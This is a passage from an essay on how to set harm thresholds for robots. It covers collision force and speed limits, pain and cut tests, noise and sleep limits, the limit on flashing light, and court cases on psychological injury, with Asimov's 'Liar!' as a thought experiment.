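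$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{k}}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_R} + \frac{1}{m_H}}.$$

As Zanella and colleagues point out, whether the hand then bounces off the robot makes no difference, because the force has already peaked.

For a quick blow to the hand, the standard's values are 280 N, a stiffness of 75 N/mm (75,000 N/m) and an effective mass of 0.6 kg. With a 4 kg robot, the limit is

$$v = \frac{280}{\sqrt{75{,}000}}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{0.6}} \approx 1.4 \text{ m/s},$$

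which is an ordinary walking pace. The limit for the chest is lower. Zanella and colleagues calculated limits for the Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm with an effective mass of about 5.5 kg by the standard's method, and their figures for the chest come to about 0.9 m/s. The formula scales that up to roughly 1 m/s for a 4 kg robot. The chest is softer than the hand, which helps, but it is also much heavier, so it stays where it is and takes more of the blow.

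A hand is light and gets knocked aside, so the robot's weight hardly affects the speed limit for it. With a 100 kg robot, $1/m_R$ almost disappears, and the limit falls only from 1.4 to 1.3 m/s. But at that speed the robot carries about 85 joules (J) of energy, and the flesh of the hand absorbs only about half a joule. Zanella and colleagues warn that the remaining energy can set the person moving. The formula has no term for what happens next, so its limit could easily allow the brush that knocked over the old man in the corridor, who broke his hip when he hit the floor.

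The limit also depends on which part of the body the robot hits. For a quick blow from the Panda arm, Zanella and colleagues' limit averages about 1.5 m/s for the chest but only 0.22 m/s for the face, across many arm positions and with a more exact estimate of the arm's effective mass. A robot that can't predict where it will hit someone has to use the limit for the face. With the standard's simpler mass estimate, that limit is 0.15 m/s, or 0.10 m/s if the robot might also trap the person against something. At 0.10 m/s, a robot would take five minutes to travel down a 30-metre corridor.

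### When the hand is trapped

A hand between a robot and a wall can't get out of the way. In the formula it behaves like an infinitely heavy object, so $1/m_H$ drops to zero and the limit becomes

$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{k\,m_R}}.$$

The contact also lasts, so the doubling for quick blows no longer applies and the permitted force is 140 N. For the 4 kg robot, the limit is about 0.26 m/s, less than a fifth of the limit for a free hand. The robot's weight also matters a great deal here, though it made almost no difference with a free hand. A 100 kg robot could approach a hand against a wall at only 0.05 m/s.

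Zanella and colleagues criticise the standard for lowering the permitted force on trapped body parts while keeping their ordinary effective masses in the formula, as if they could still recoil. For the 4 kg robot and the hand, the formula then permits 0.7 m/s. At that speed, the robot presses on a trapped hand with nearly 390 N, almost three times the force limit. They found the largest gaps for the neck, hands and arms.

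The correction covers only the robot's momentum. A motor that keeps pushing after the impact adds force, so the robot also has to detect the contact and stop. The limits also don't cover long or repeated contact, such as guiding a worker's arm through the same movement all day, which could strain a joint without reaching the pain threshold.

### Volunteers and pendulums

The doubling for quick blows rested on older evidence, so DGUV paid for tests with real impacts. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation in Magdeburg tested 112 healthy volunteers of working age at 28 points on the body. They used a plunger for slow pinching and a pendulum for blows. The pendulum swung a little faster each time until the volunteer said the last blow had hurt. Volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds through headphones so they wouldn't tense up before the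 impact. Doctors ruled out the neck muscle as too dangerous to hit.

Pain thresholds varied between people at least as much as in Mainz. For blows with a blunt, padded surface, the average threshold was 178 N on the thigh, with a standard deviation of 85 N. On the forehead it was 117 N with a standard deviation of 98 N, so a blow that one person barely minded was well past another's pain threshold. Men had higher thresholds than women at many of the points. Nobody was injured, even slightly.

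The tests only partly support the doubling. With the blunt surface, the limits for blows were between 1.1 and 2.7 times the limits for pinching. Doubling is cautious for the pad of the forefinger, but on the upper arm, where the blow limit was only about 1.2 times the pinching limit, it allows blows well above the point where pain begins.

The Fraunhofer researchers also had reason to doubt some of the older pressure limits. They repeated the Mainz procedure on 11 people with the same kind of plunger. On the abdomen, the Mainz pressure at the 90th percentile was nearly seven times theirs. Korean researchers who had repeated the procedure with 90 men also got far lower pressures there than Mainz. Eleven people are too few to settle the matter, but two laboratories got lower pressures than Mainz, which is worrying because engineers treat the Mainz table as a safety limit.

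A later Korean experiment, reported in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, came closer to a real accident because it left the volunteers free to move. A pendulum of about 13 kg hit 37 men, aged 19 to 32, on the upper arm and thigh, at speeds that increased from 0.8 m/s to at most 2 m/s. It had two heads, a wedge with a rounded edge and a cylinder with a radius of 40 mm. The wedge caused pain at lower forces than the cylinder and reddened the skin of the thigh in two cases, but nobody bruised. The researchers had wanted to include women, but too few applied.

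The Korean limits were higher than the Fraunhofer ones and lower than the standard's. The Fraunhofer limits were lower partly because the team used a smaller contact surface and strapped its volunteers' limbs in place, and a limb that can give way takes less of the blow. In both sets of tests, pain began below the force that the standard allows, as one would expect if the standard's force limits describe the start of injury.

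### Whether pain is too strict a line

The main complaint about pain limits is that they make robots slow. Permitted speed is proportional to permitted force. The Fraunhofer researchers put the onset of bruising or swelling at roughly three times the load that causes pain, so moving the threshold from pain to bruises would let a robot go about three times as fast. The researchers called for a field-wide discussion about adding the onset of injury to future standards. Kirschner and colleagues also list "zero pain tolerance" among the conservative assumptions that make the present rules inflexible.

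Pain is also a subjective measure. It depends on mood and attention as well as force, and some volunteers probably stopped too early or too late. Zanella and colleagues note that thresholds for damage vary less between people than pain thresholds do, because they depend on whether tissue failed.

Researchers know very little about where mild injury begins. Most injury data come from corpses, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which provide little information about bruises on a living arm. Pain is the lowest threshold researchers can measure reliably, and they can measure it in hundreds of people without harming them. Zanella and colleagues accept it as a conservative substitute for the injury threshold because they assume that pressure too weak to hurt is also too weak to injure. The 16 bruises in Mainz show that this assumption can fail, though rarely and only slightly.

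Part of the disagreement arises because pain onset is used both to define injury and to set a safety margin. It is too low as a definition of injury, since the Fraunhofer team repeatedly took 112 people past it without injuring any of them. It looks much better as a safety margin, especially for a machine that can't identify the person it is about to hit. A factor of three between pain and bruising is less generous than it sounds, because it is about the size of the gap between the sensitive and the tough volunteers in Mainz, all of whom were healthy. DGUV's practice of choosing between pain and slight injury according to the risk therefore seems sensible. A worker who bumps into the same robot forty times a shift should not have to feel pain each time, but a bruise from a malfunction once in several years is easier to accept.

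### Cuts and energy

Pain tests used blunt or rounded surfaces, but robots also carry sheet metal, tools and broken parts. Researchers can't test sharp edges on volunteers, so Kirschner and colleagues used pigs' feet. They tied thawed feet to a pendulum that stood in for a human arm, with the small rear claws as fingers. They then swung a second pendulum, which stood in for the robot, into the feet. Across 1,080 tests, they varied the robot's effective mass, its speed (from 1 to 2 m/s), the contact angle and the shape of the metal. The metal slid along the skin instead of hitting it square on.

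They counted 409 imprints in the skin, 107 cuts, 50 grazes and seven tendon injuries. Imprints don't count as injuries on their scale. The skin stayed free of cuts and grazes below a kinetic energy of 0.78 J for a raw edge, 1.10 J for a metal sheet 1.6 mm thick and 2.68 J for a wedge. Energy is convenient for a robot's controller because it depends only on the robot's mass and speed and needs no estimate of how stiff the person's flesh is.

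The table shows these limits as speeds for a 4 kg robot, beside the standard's limits for the hand. The speeds are calculated from $v = \sqrt{2E/m_R}$, where $E$ is the permitted energy.

| Contact with the hand | Limit | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick blunt blow, hand free to move | 280 N | 1.4 m/s |
| Blunt contact, hand trapped | 140 N | 0.26 m/s |
| Sliding contact with a wedge | 2.68 J | 1.2 m/s |
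| Sliding contact with a thin sheet | 1.10 J | 0.74 m/s |
| Sliding contact with a raw edge | 0.78 J | 0.62 m/s |

A robot that keeps to the force limit for a blunt blow can therefore still cut someone if it is holding something sharp. The separate limit on pressure should slow it down, but applying that limit requires knowing the contact area, which changes with every object the robot picks up.

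These energy limits are provisional. They apply only to hands and fingers, and only to an arm that can swing freely. A square hit is worse than a sliding one, and comparison with earlier tests suggests that it cuts at less than half the energy. The limit for the raw edge is also close to the lowest energy tested on an edge, about 0.7 J, and Kirschner and colleagues say it needs checking at lower energies. Pig skin is tough, so human limits are unlikely to be higher. A thawed foot can't feel pain or develop a bruise, so the tests can detect only damage that breaks the skin.

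Their threshold is strict in that it counts every cut, however shallow. They observe that current standards would treat even a paper cut as unacceptable, and write that the limits could rise if robot makers came to tolerate shallow cuts as long as they were rare. Tests on pigs' feet can't settle whether people should put up with such cuts.

### Outside the factory

None of these limits was designed for a hospital corridor. ISO 10218-2 excludes robots used for a person's healthcare, service robots, and consumer products that the public can come into contact with (ISO, 2025). It also doesn't cover hazards that arise when the public or "non-working adults" have access. The nurse is at work, but the baby, the visitor and the 86-year-old man are not. Nobody under 16 or over 67 took part in the Mainz tests, the Fraunhofer tests or the Korean pendulum tests, so the results provide little evidence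 about a toddler's skull or an old man's thin skin.

Robots that look after people at home or in care have their own standard, ISO 13482, which ISO set out to revise to cover service robots more widely. Humanoid robots, which makers hope to sell to both factories and households, fit neither category neatly. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that work on the key safety standards lags behind the technology.

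China is trying to catch up by writing many standards at once. In August 2026 its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) proposed at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including some on safety, according to People's Daily Online's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). In December, MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) opened a one-week consultation on plans for nine mandatory national standards. The first on the list covers humanoids' electrical safety, which protects people from shocks and fires but not from being hit by a robot's arm.

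A lawsuit in the United States shows how far a humanoid might exceed the pain limits. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He claims that it fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). Figure AI denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed him for poor performance (Robotics & Automation News, 2025).

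Gruendel had run impact tests on the company's Figure 02 robot. According to Futurism, he alleges that it moved at "super-human speed" and hit with "twenty times" the threshold of pain, and he estimated the force at more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult's skull. No court has tested these figures. If they are right, this robot's blows would far exceed the thresholds for both pain and bruising, so the dispute over which to use hardly matters here. In the standard's model, force is proportional to speed, so the arm would have to move at a twentieth of the speed to bring the force down to the onset of pain.

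## Noise, flashing light and sensory overload

Noise usually injures people gradually, whereas a robot's arm injures someone at a particular moment or not at all. A man who works beside a loud machine may feel no pain, go home with slightly dull hearing and recover overnight. He can repeat this for years before he notices that he can't follow a conversation in a restaurant, and nobody could identify which hour of noise injured him.

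### How sound adds up

Loud noise damages the cochlea, the snail-shaped organ of the inner ear. Sound moves the fluid inside it, the fluid moves tiny hair cells, and the cells send electrical signals to the brain. Too much sound tires the cells until they stop responding, according to *Guidelines for safe listening devices/systems* (2018), which the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU) wrote with the World Health Organization (WHO). This dulls hearing for a few minutes to a few days. The cells recover in quiet, but repeated overexposure kills them and makes the hearing loss permanent.

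When the injury begins depends partly on the test. *Inflection Points in Hearing Deterioration* found significant hearing loss after four to five years of steady noise, but a test of the faint sounds the inner ear gives off detected the decline a year before an ordinary hearing test did. Some damage may come even earlier. In animals, noise can destroy the connections between hair cells and the auditory nerve while hearing test results stay normal, a condition called hidden hearing loss. *Broadband Noise Acoustic Stapedial Reflex Thresholds* points out that clinicians have no marker for diagnosing it in humans. Wang, Aiken and Wang (2025), in *Consequences and Mechanisms of Noise‐Induced Cochlear Synaptopathy and Hidden Hearing Loss*, find evidence that some of the connections repair themselves, and they doubt researchers' earlier assumption that the damage makes speech harder to follow in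 a noisy room.

The damage accumulates over many hours, so safety limits apply to the total exposure, or dose. The dose is calculated from sound levels in decibels (dB), a logarithmic unit. An extra 10 dB means ten times the sound energy, and an extra 3 dB about doubles it, because $10\log_{10}2 \approx 3$. The A in dB(A) refers to a filter that weights pitches roughly as the ear does, so a deep rumble counts for less than a whine of the same physical strength.

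The best-known limit for workers comes from NIOSH's *Criteria for a Recommended Standard* (1998). NIOSH, the US government's research institute for safety at work, recommends at most 85 dB(A) over an eight-hour day and halves the time for every 3 dB above that. If $L$ is the level in dB(A), the permitted time in hours is

$$T = \frac{8}{2^{(L-85)/3}}.$$

At 94 dB(A), about as loud as a power tool, the exponent is 3, so $T = 8/8 = 1$ hour. At 100 dB(A), the exponent is 5, so $T = 8/32$ of an hour, or 15 minutes.

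Most people hear several levels in a day. To combine them, NIOSH divides the time $C$ spent at each level by the time permitted at that level and adds up the fractions:

$$D = 100\left(\frac{C_1}{T_1} + \frac{C_2}{T_2} + \dots\right).$$

Suppose a hospital porter spends two hours near a floor-scrubbing robot at 88 dB(A), where the limit is four hours, and half an hour in a plant room at 94 dB(A), where the limit is one hour. Each exposure is half the allowed daily dose, and together they reach 100%, which NIOSH considers hazardous. This is a practical example of the problem raised by the robots that each knock the same patient's bed. A microphone on the scrubbing robot can't solve it, because it can't measure the porter's exposure elsewhere.

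The formula is based on the assumption that equal amounts of sound energy do equal damage however they are spread over the day. But the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the legal limit, allows 90 dB(A) for eight hours and halves the time only for every 5 dB increase, on the theory that breaks in the noise let the ears recover. At 100 dB(A), OSHA permits two hours, eight times as long as NIOSH. NIOSH recommended the 5 dB rule in 1972 and later abandoned it. Animals do recover somewhat in quiet periods, but breaks in factory noise are rarely quiet or regular enough to give workers the same benefit.

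### Losses that the limit allows

NIOSH estimates that 8% of workers exposed to noise at its limit of 85 dB(A) for 40 years will have a hearing impairment that they would not otherwise have had. At OSHA's limit of 90 dB(A), the figure is 25%.

Both percentages depend on what counts as an impairment. NIOSH counts hearing as impaired when the average loss across four pitches that matter for understanding speech is more than 25 dB, a cutoff it calls the fence. A worker with a 20 dB loss is not counted as impaired, although he hears worse than he did. Choosing a noise limit therefore means deciding both how much loss is too much and how many people may suffer it.

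The 8% estimate is also uncertain because it depends on how the data are analyzed. In 1972, NIOSH estimated that the extra risk at 85 dB(A) was 16%. The later figure comes from the same surveys, carried out between 1968 and 1971, which yielded 1,172 usable hearing tests. For the later estimate, statisticians fitted curves instead of straight lines, and NIOSH added a higher frequency to its definition of impairment. Newer data would not have helped much, because so many workers now wear ear protection that researchers can't tell what the noise alone would have done.

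*Why Are Noise Exposure Guidelines So Complex?* (Eichwald, Themann and colleagues, 2022) compares other limits, which rest on different choices. The US Environmental Protection Agency chose 70 dB(A), averaged over 24 hours, to protect 96% of people from losing more than 5 dB of hearing at a single high pitch. For concerts, WHO accepts 100 dB(A), averaged over 15 minutes, and admits that some listeners may damage their hearing at that level. It didn't set a lower limit because neither performers nor audiences would have accepted one. WHO recommends 94 dB(A) or less for children's events and 90 dB(A) or less for very young children.

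Someone applying a strict rule against injury could not accept this reasoning, because an employer who keeps noise to 85 dB(A) can still expect some staff to lose some of their hearing, and can't tell in advance which ones. A robot that kept its noise within the NIOSH limit would be following good professional practice and would still injure people over a long enough career.

Sudden peaks of noise need a separate limit because a single bang can injure the ear. NIOSH sets a ceiling of 140 dB. Kryter and colleagues proposed that number in 1966, and Ward, another hearing researcher, later called it "little more than a guess". Experiments with chinchillas have since given it some support. The critical level for chinchillas is between 119 and 125 dB, and adding 20 dB because their ears are more sensitive than human ears gives 139 to 145 dB for people.

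Below the ceiling, NIOSH counts bangs towards the daily dose like any other sound, though they may do more damage than steady noise of equal energy. In one study, men who worked drop-forge hammers had substantially worse hearing than weavers exposed to the same total sound energy as steady noise. Other studies of forges found hearing losses close to those predicted from total energy. A cautious designer of a robot that clatters metal trays would reduce the peaks first.

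### Five decibels between adults and children

The ITU guidelines for phones and music players are unusual in setting two thresholds. The weekly reference dose is 40 hours at 80 dB(A) for adults and 40 hours at 75 dB(A) for children and other "sensitive users".

A gap of 5 dB sounds small. In energy, it is

$$10^{-5/10} \approx 0.32,$$

so a child's weekly allowance is about a third of an adult's. ITU expresses the doses as sound pressure squared multiplied by time, which gives 1.6 and 0.51 pascal-squared hours. NIOSH's limit for a 40-hour working week is another 5 dB above the adult allowance, so a worker may receive ten times as much sound energy on the job as a child may receive from a phone.

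| Sound level | Worker, per day (NIOSH) | Adult, per week (ITU) | Sensitive user, per week (ITU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 dB(A) | 6 h 21 min | 10 h | 3 h 15 min |
| 89 dB(A) | 3 h 10 min | 5 h | 1 h 36 min |
| 95 dB(A) | 48 min | 1 h 15 min | 24 min |
| 101 dB(A) | 12 min | 19 min | 6 min |
| 107 dB(A) | 3 min | 4.5 min | 1.5 min |

Users choose a mode when they first switch the device on, so it doesn't have to detect who is sensitive. WHO's *Safe listening devices and systems* adds a volume control that parents can lock with a password. When the week's sound allowance runs out, the device warns users and asks them to turn the sound down or accept the risk. If they do nothing, it lowers the volume automatically. AIHA (2025), the American association of workplace health specialists, reported that ITU's *Safe listening for video gameplay and esports* (2024) applies the same principles to games,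 again with 80 and 75 dB(A).

A machine can follow this relative threshold, but the measurements behind it are rough. A 3 dB error doubles the estimated dose, and the fit of an earphone alone can cause a larger error. The ITU expects estimates to be wrong by hundreds of percent and advises manufacturers not to show a reassuring green light at low doses.

The limit for children is also open to dispute. Roberts and Neitzel (2019), in *Noise exposure limit for children in recreational settings*, sought a limit that would protect 99% of children from losing more than 5 dB of hearing at one high pitch over 18 years. A standard model of hearing loss gave 82 dB(A) for eight hours a day. They subtracted 2 dB as a safety margin, which left the equivalent of 75 dB(A) around the clock. Over a week, that is about four times ITU's allowance for children. Part of the gap may be reasonable, since ITU counts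 only the sound from the device and a child also hears traffic, school and other people's music.

Roberts and Neitzel give two kinds of reason for treating children separately. The first is that children's ears may be more vulnerable to noise, though the evidence is limited. Mice exposed to noise when young lose more hearing in old age, but nobody has followed children for long enough to check whether they do too. The second is that the same hearing loss may harm a child more than an adult, since even slight loss is associated with poorer results at school. This second reason would justify a lower limit even if children's ears were as resistant to noise as adults'.

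### Sleep

Noise can do harm at levels too low to damage hearing. In a review for the *WHO Environmental Noise Guidelines for the European Region*, Basner and McGuire (2018) report that sleepers' bodies occasionally react to sounds as quiet as 33 dB(A). The chance of a reaction rises smoothly with loudness. Each extra 10 dB indoors raised the odds of waking by about 35% for aircraft, road and rail noise alike. The curve has no jump at which a regulator could set the limit, so the choice depends on expert judgement and politics.

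It is also normal for a healthy adult to wake briefly about 20 times a night and forget nearly all of it, and nobody knows how many extra awakenings a person can have before they matter. Sleepers only partly get used to noise, and their heart rate and blood pressure adapt less than their brains do. Basner and McGuire list older people, children, shift workers and patients with existing disorders as groups at particular risk, and most of these groups are present in a hospital at night.

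A noise dose, which totals sound energy over time, is a poor measure of how much a robot disturbs sleep. If the delivery robot rattles over the door sill ten times in an eight-hour night, for two seconds each time at 65 dB(A), the sound energy averaged over the night equals that of a steady hum of about 33 dB(A). Few people would mind that hum, but the rattles could wake the baby ten times. For a single night, the number and loudness of separate noises predict disturbed sleep better than the average does, so a robot on a ward needs limits on how loud each noise is and how many it makes.

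Whether disturbed sleep is an injury depends on how long it goes on. One bad night is a hurt at most, but years of them may contribute to disease. The European Environment Agency's *Environmental noise in Europe 2025* (2025) estimates that transport noise severely disturbs the sleep of 4.6 million people, and links the noise to 66,000 premature deaths and 50,000 new cases of cardiovascular disease. These are population-wide estimates, and no doctor could identify the people affected.

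Surveys of disturbed sleep call for some caution too. When researchers asked people how badly road noise disturbed their sleep, 10 dB more noise doubled the odds of a serious complaint, but the link almost vanished when they asked about sleep without mentioning noise. Some people may blame noise for nights that were bad anyway. The recordings of sleepers' brain activity avoid this problem and still show an effect.

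### When ordinary sound is too much

For people with hyperacusis, an abnormal sensitivity to sound, everyday noises such as clattering plates are unbearably loud and sometimes painful. *From hidden hearing loss to supranormal auditory processing* describes one hypothesis, which links hyperacusis to hidden hearing loss. Under this hypothesis, the damaged auditory nerve sends the brain a weaker signal, and the brain compensates by amplifying it too much.

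Audiologists measure tolerance much as the Mainz researchers measured pressure pain. They play tones of increasing loudness and ask the person to say when the sound becomes uncomfortable. People with normal hearing typically stop them at around 100 dB above the faintest sound a normal ear can detect. Hashir Aazh and Brian Moore, who study hyperacusis, have suggested 77 dB as a cut-off for diagnosing it. The test is crude because the result depends on how the audiologist words the instructions, and a pure tone in a silent booth is very unlike the noise of a canteen.

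Sensory overload occurs when sounds, lights, smells and touches are more numerous or intense than a person can filter, and she can no longer think, speak or act normally. Anyone can experience it, but it is especially common among autistic people. Unusual reactions to sensory input have been among the diagnostic criteria for autism since 2013. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Zachary Williams and colleagues estimated that about 41% of autistic people have hyperacusis at any given time and about 61% have it at some point in their lives. Most of the evidence came from interviews and questionnaires.

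Laboratory measurements are scarcer. In 2004, Stéphanie Khalfa and colleagues compared 11 autistic children and adolescents with 11 others of the same age and sex. The autistic group had a narrower range between the faintest sound they could hear and the loudest they could tolerate, and they rated the same tone as louder. The study was very small and tested only hearing. Overload usually involves several senses at once and varies with tiredness and how much control the person has over the noise, so nobody can tell from a sound-booth measurement whether a busy corridor will be too much for someone on a given afternoon.

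The argument for calling sensory overload an injury is that it impairs a person's abilities. Someone who can't speak or find her way out of a building for half an hour has temporarily lost important abilities. American law treats the temporary loss of the use of a limb as a substantial bodily injury if the loss is serious enough, and it seems odd to value the use of an arm above the ability to speak. McLeod and colleagues defend an account of harm based on impaired capacities, under which overload would more clearly count as harm than a sharp pain that leaves the person able to carry on.

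One argument against counting overload as an injury is that it normally passes once the person reaches somewhere quiet, and no test shows damage afterwards. If a temporary loss of composure is an injury, then panic before an exam may be one too. A ban on causing overload would also be hard for a robot to follow, because it can't identify everyone who is susceptible, and other people need to hear some of the sounds that trigger it. An alarm quiet enough for the most sensitive person on a hospital ward might be too quiet to warn anyone else.

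The practical objection is a good reason not to forbid every machine from ever causing overload, but it doesn't show that overload is mild. Distress seems the better word for a single episode that passes, and injury for one that leads to lasting illness or makes someone hurt herself trying to escape. In either case, if a robot knows that a patient can't bear its reversing beeper, there is little excuse for using it in her room.

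The safety standard for audio and computer equipment, which ITU quotes, protects ordinary people from both pain and injury in normal use. If a part fails, the standard protects them only from injury. It protects trained staff only from injury, even in normal use. The standard therefore gives pain some weight, but less than injury, and a rule for robots could treat sensory overload the same way.

### One limit for flashing light

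Flashing light is harmless to most people, but it can trigger a seizure within seconds in people with photosensitive epilepsy. a11ybot's *2.3.1 Three Flashes or Below Threshold*, a web-accessibility guide, puts the prevalence at roughly 1 in 4,000, so a television audience of four million would include about a thousand people with the condition.

On 16 December 1997, an episode of the children's cartoon *Pokémon* in Japan showed an explosion as red and blue frames alternating about twelve times a second. The sequence lasted only a few seconds, but ambulances took 685 viewers to hospital, most of them children, with symptoms that ranged from nausea to convulsions. Many had never had a seizure before, so a warning addressed to people with epilepsy would not have reached them. Japanese broadcasters adopted limits on flashing the following year. British regulators had already done so after a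 noodle commercial caused seizures in 1993.

W3C, which sets technical standards for the web, has a similar rule. According to its *Understanding SC 2.3.1 Three Flashes or Below Threshold (Level A)*, nothing on a page may flash more than three times in any second unless the flashes are small or faint enough to stay below set thresholds. The limit applies to the whole page and to every visitor. NYU's *Definition for WCAG 2.0 success criterion 2.3.1* states that the purpose is to let people see all the content without having a seizure.

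For flashing light, a uniform threshold set by the needs of about one person in 4,000 works well. It restricts little, because hardly anyone needs a screen or a robot's warning lamp to flash more than three times a second, and software can count flashes without information about who is watching. Neither advantage applies to noise. A limit of 33 dB(A) would protect nearly every sleeper, but no working hospital could meet it. In nuisance cases, courts generally judge noise by its effect on an ordinary person.

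A seizure is also easier to classify as an injury than sensory overload is, although many seizures leave no lasting damage. Doctors can observe a seizure, and it can kill someone who is driving or standing at the top of a staircase. If people count it as an injury for those reasons, permanent damage can't be the only test, which gives some support to counting the worst episodes of overload as injuries too.

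Some people send flashing images to trigger seizures in people with epilepsy. When Zach, an eight-year-old with epilepsy, was raising money for the Epilepsy Society, trolls flooded the charity's social media profile with such images. Zach was unharmed, but others reported seizures, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Section 183 of the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* now makes it a crime to send such images when it is reasonably foreseeable that someone with epilepsy will see them and the sender intends that person harm. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to the London barristers' chambers 25 Bedford Row.

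The offence covers any image that carries a risk of causing a seizure in a photosensitive person, however many times it flashes per second. It defines harm as a seizure or "alarm or distress", so a sender who meant only to frighten someone can be guilty. Ministers were less willing to count distress in general, and in November 2022 they dropped a broader offence based on harmful messages after critics warned of its effects on free speech, as Woods and Antoniou explain in *The OSB and the Part 10 Comms Offences*. Distress still counts as harm in the narrower offence, but the sender has to intend it and the images have to be capable of causing a seizure.

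## Emotional distress and psychological injury

Herbie, the robot in Asimov's story "Liar!", can read minds. Because he can see how his words will make people feel, he applies the First Law to feelings as well as bodies. Shmoop's study guide *RB-34, aka Herbie* quotes some of the injuries he tries to avoid, including "deflation of one's ego" and "the blasting of one's hopes". To please Susan Calvin, who works for the company that built him, he assures her that a colleague is in love with her, and she is very upset when she learns that it isn't true.

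Herbie then faces a conflict that lying can't resolve. Two of Calvin's colleagues, Lanning and Bogert, want him to tell them why he can read minds, but they also want to work it out for themselves. An answer would wound their pride, and silence would frustrate them. In a passage quoted in Shmoop's *I, Robot "Liar!" Summary*, Calvin tells Herbie that he can't answer "because that would hurt and you mustn't hurt", but that keeping quiet hurts them too. Herbie then becomes catatonic.

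If distress of any size breaks the rule, a robot that deals with people will often have no permitted action. A robot that books hospital appointments will disappoint one of two patients if only one appointment is left. Doing nothing doesn't help, since the First Law also forbids harm through inaction. Herbie makes things worse by attending mainly to how people will feel in the next few minutes. Had he considered Calvin's feelings over the next month, he would probably have told her the truth. Taking the longer view wouldn't help with Lanning and Bogert, who will be annoyed either way. In their case, Herbie needs either a threshold above annoyance or permission to choose the smaller hurt.

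### When fear becomes bodily harm

The Offences against the Person Act 1861 punishes an assault that causes "actual bodily harm" and has separate offences for "grievous bodily harm". It doesn't mention mental harm, so English judges had to find a threshold for it.

The modern test comes from the Court of Appeal's *R v Chan Fook* (1993). Chan Fook suspected a student, Sidney Martins, of stealing his fiancée's engagement ring. He interrogated Martins aggressively, dragged him upstairs and locked him in a second-floor room. Martins fell and fractured his wrist while trying to escape through the window, but the prosecution didn't rely on the fall. It alleged that Chan Fook had bruised Martins by hitting him, which Chan Fook denied, and argued that even without a bruise, Martins's terrified state was itself actual bodily harm.

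The court rejected that argument and quashed the conviction. It accepted that the body includes the brain and nervous system, so a psychiatric illness can be bodily harm. The harm need not be permanent, but it must not be "so trivial as to be wholly insignificant". Fear, distress and panic don't count, however extreme. The prosecution must call an expert to show that the victim has an identifiable clinical condition, unless the defence admits the point.

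One of the court's reasons was that simple assault, the lesser offence, already covers making someone fear immediate violence. If that fear were also bodily harm, many simple assaults would automatically become the more serious crime.

The court accepted that pain can make an otherwise trivial bodily injury count, so a sore bruise may be enough, but an evening of terror never is. This distinction is hard to defend as a measure of how badly a person has fared. It makes more sense when two offences cover different harms, but a robot with a single rule has no second rule to cover the harms that the first excludes.

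Defence lawyers challenged the test in the House of Lords in *Regina v. Burstow, Regina v. Ireland* (1997). Ireland had made repeated silent telephone calls to three women over three months, mostly at night. Burstow had already been to prison for harassing a woman after she broke off their relationship. The new charge covered eight months in 1995, when he continued to make silent and abusive calls, sent her a menacing note and often appeared at her home and workplace. She developed a severe depressive illness. The judges decided that neither man needed to touch anyone to cause bodily harm, and upheld both three-year sentences. Lord Steyn distinguished anxiety disorders and depression from "simple states of fear, or problems in coping with every day life", and left it to psychiatrists to say where the boundary lies.

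Lord Steyn also described lesser offences that require no injury. Persistently using the telephone to cause "annoyance, inconvenience or needless anxiety", for example, carried up to six months in prison. English law therefore does punish people for causing distress, but guilt depends on what they did, how often and why. A test based on conduct would suit a robot rather well, because it can count how often it has startled a patient far more easily than it can diagnose a psychological injury.

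The hardest case for the test is the Court of Appeal's *R v D* (2006), usually called *Dhaliwal*. A woman killed herself in 2005, and prosecutors alleged that her husband had abused her for years, mostly psychologically. Three experts studied her diary and other records. One psychiatrist diagnosed a depressive disorder, and another found no identifiable illness. A clinical psychologist found features of depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, but not enough to diagnose either, and concluded that the woman had suffered "psychological injury".

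The prosecution's experts were divided, so it conceded that no jury could be sure she had a recognised illness, and argued that psychological injury should be enough. The court rejected this argument, saying that a wider test would make the law uncertain and that medical experts would disagree about how to apply it. The husband was acquitted without a jury considering the evidence.

But the experts had disagreed about the narrow test too. The judges remarked that the case would have gone ahead, subject to argument over what caused the suicide, if the prosecution had relied on the first psychiatrist alone. Whether a jury could treat her condition as bodily harm therefore depended partly on how many experts the prosecutors had consulted. The judgment also cites a Law Commission report in which one medical adviser called the overlap between mental health and illness "so large a grey area" that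 diagnosis didn't suit this legal purpose.

The court also relied on the wording of the 1861 Act. The prosecution pointed out that English sentencing law defined serious harm to include injury "whether physical or psychological". The judges replied that the sentencing statutes referred to "personal injury", whereas the 1861 Act refers to "bodily harm". That reasoning doesn't apply to Asimov's rule, which forbids injuring a human being and doesn't mention the body.

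### A diagnosis or a disturbance

Canada's Supreme Court dropped the need for a diagnosis in civil claims for mental injury in *Saadati v. Moorhead* (2017). Another vehicle had hit Saadati's truck. The trial judge found no physical injury, but friends and family testified that his personality had changed and that he had trouble thinking clearly. The judge awarded him $100,000. An appeal court overturned the award because he hadn't proved a recognised psychiatric condition, but the Supreme Court restored it.

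In the passages reproduced in BC Injury Law's *Supreme Court of Canada*, the court argued mainly that the law should treat mental and physical injuries equally. People with physical injuries don't have to show that their condition has a particular label in a medical classification, so people with mental injuries shouldn't have to either. They must instead show a disturbance that is "serious and prolonged" and goes beyond the "ordinary annoyances, anxieties and fears" of life. Judges should consider how much it impaired the person's thinking and daily activities, how long it lasted, and what treatment the person had. Expert evidence helps but isn't compulsory. The court was also clear that mere upset is not an injury, because the law recognises no right to happiness.

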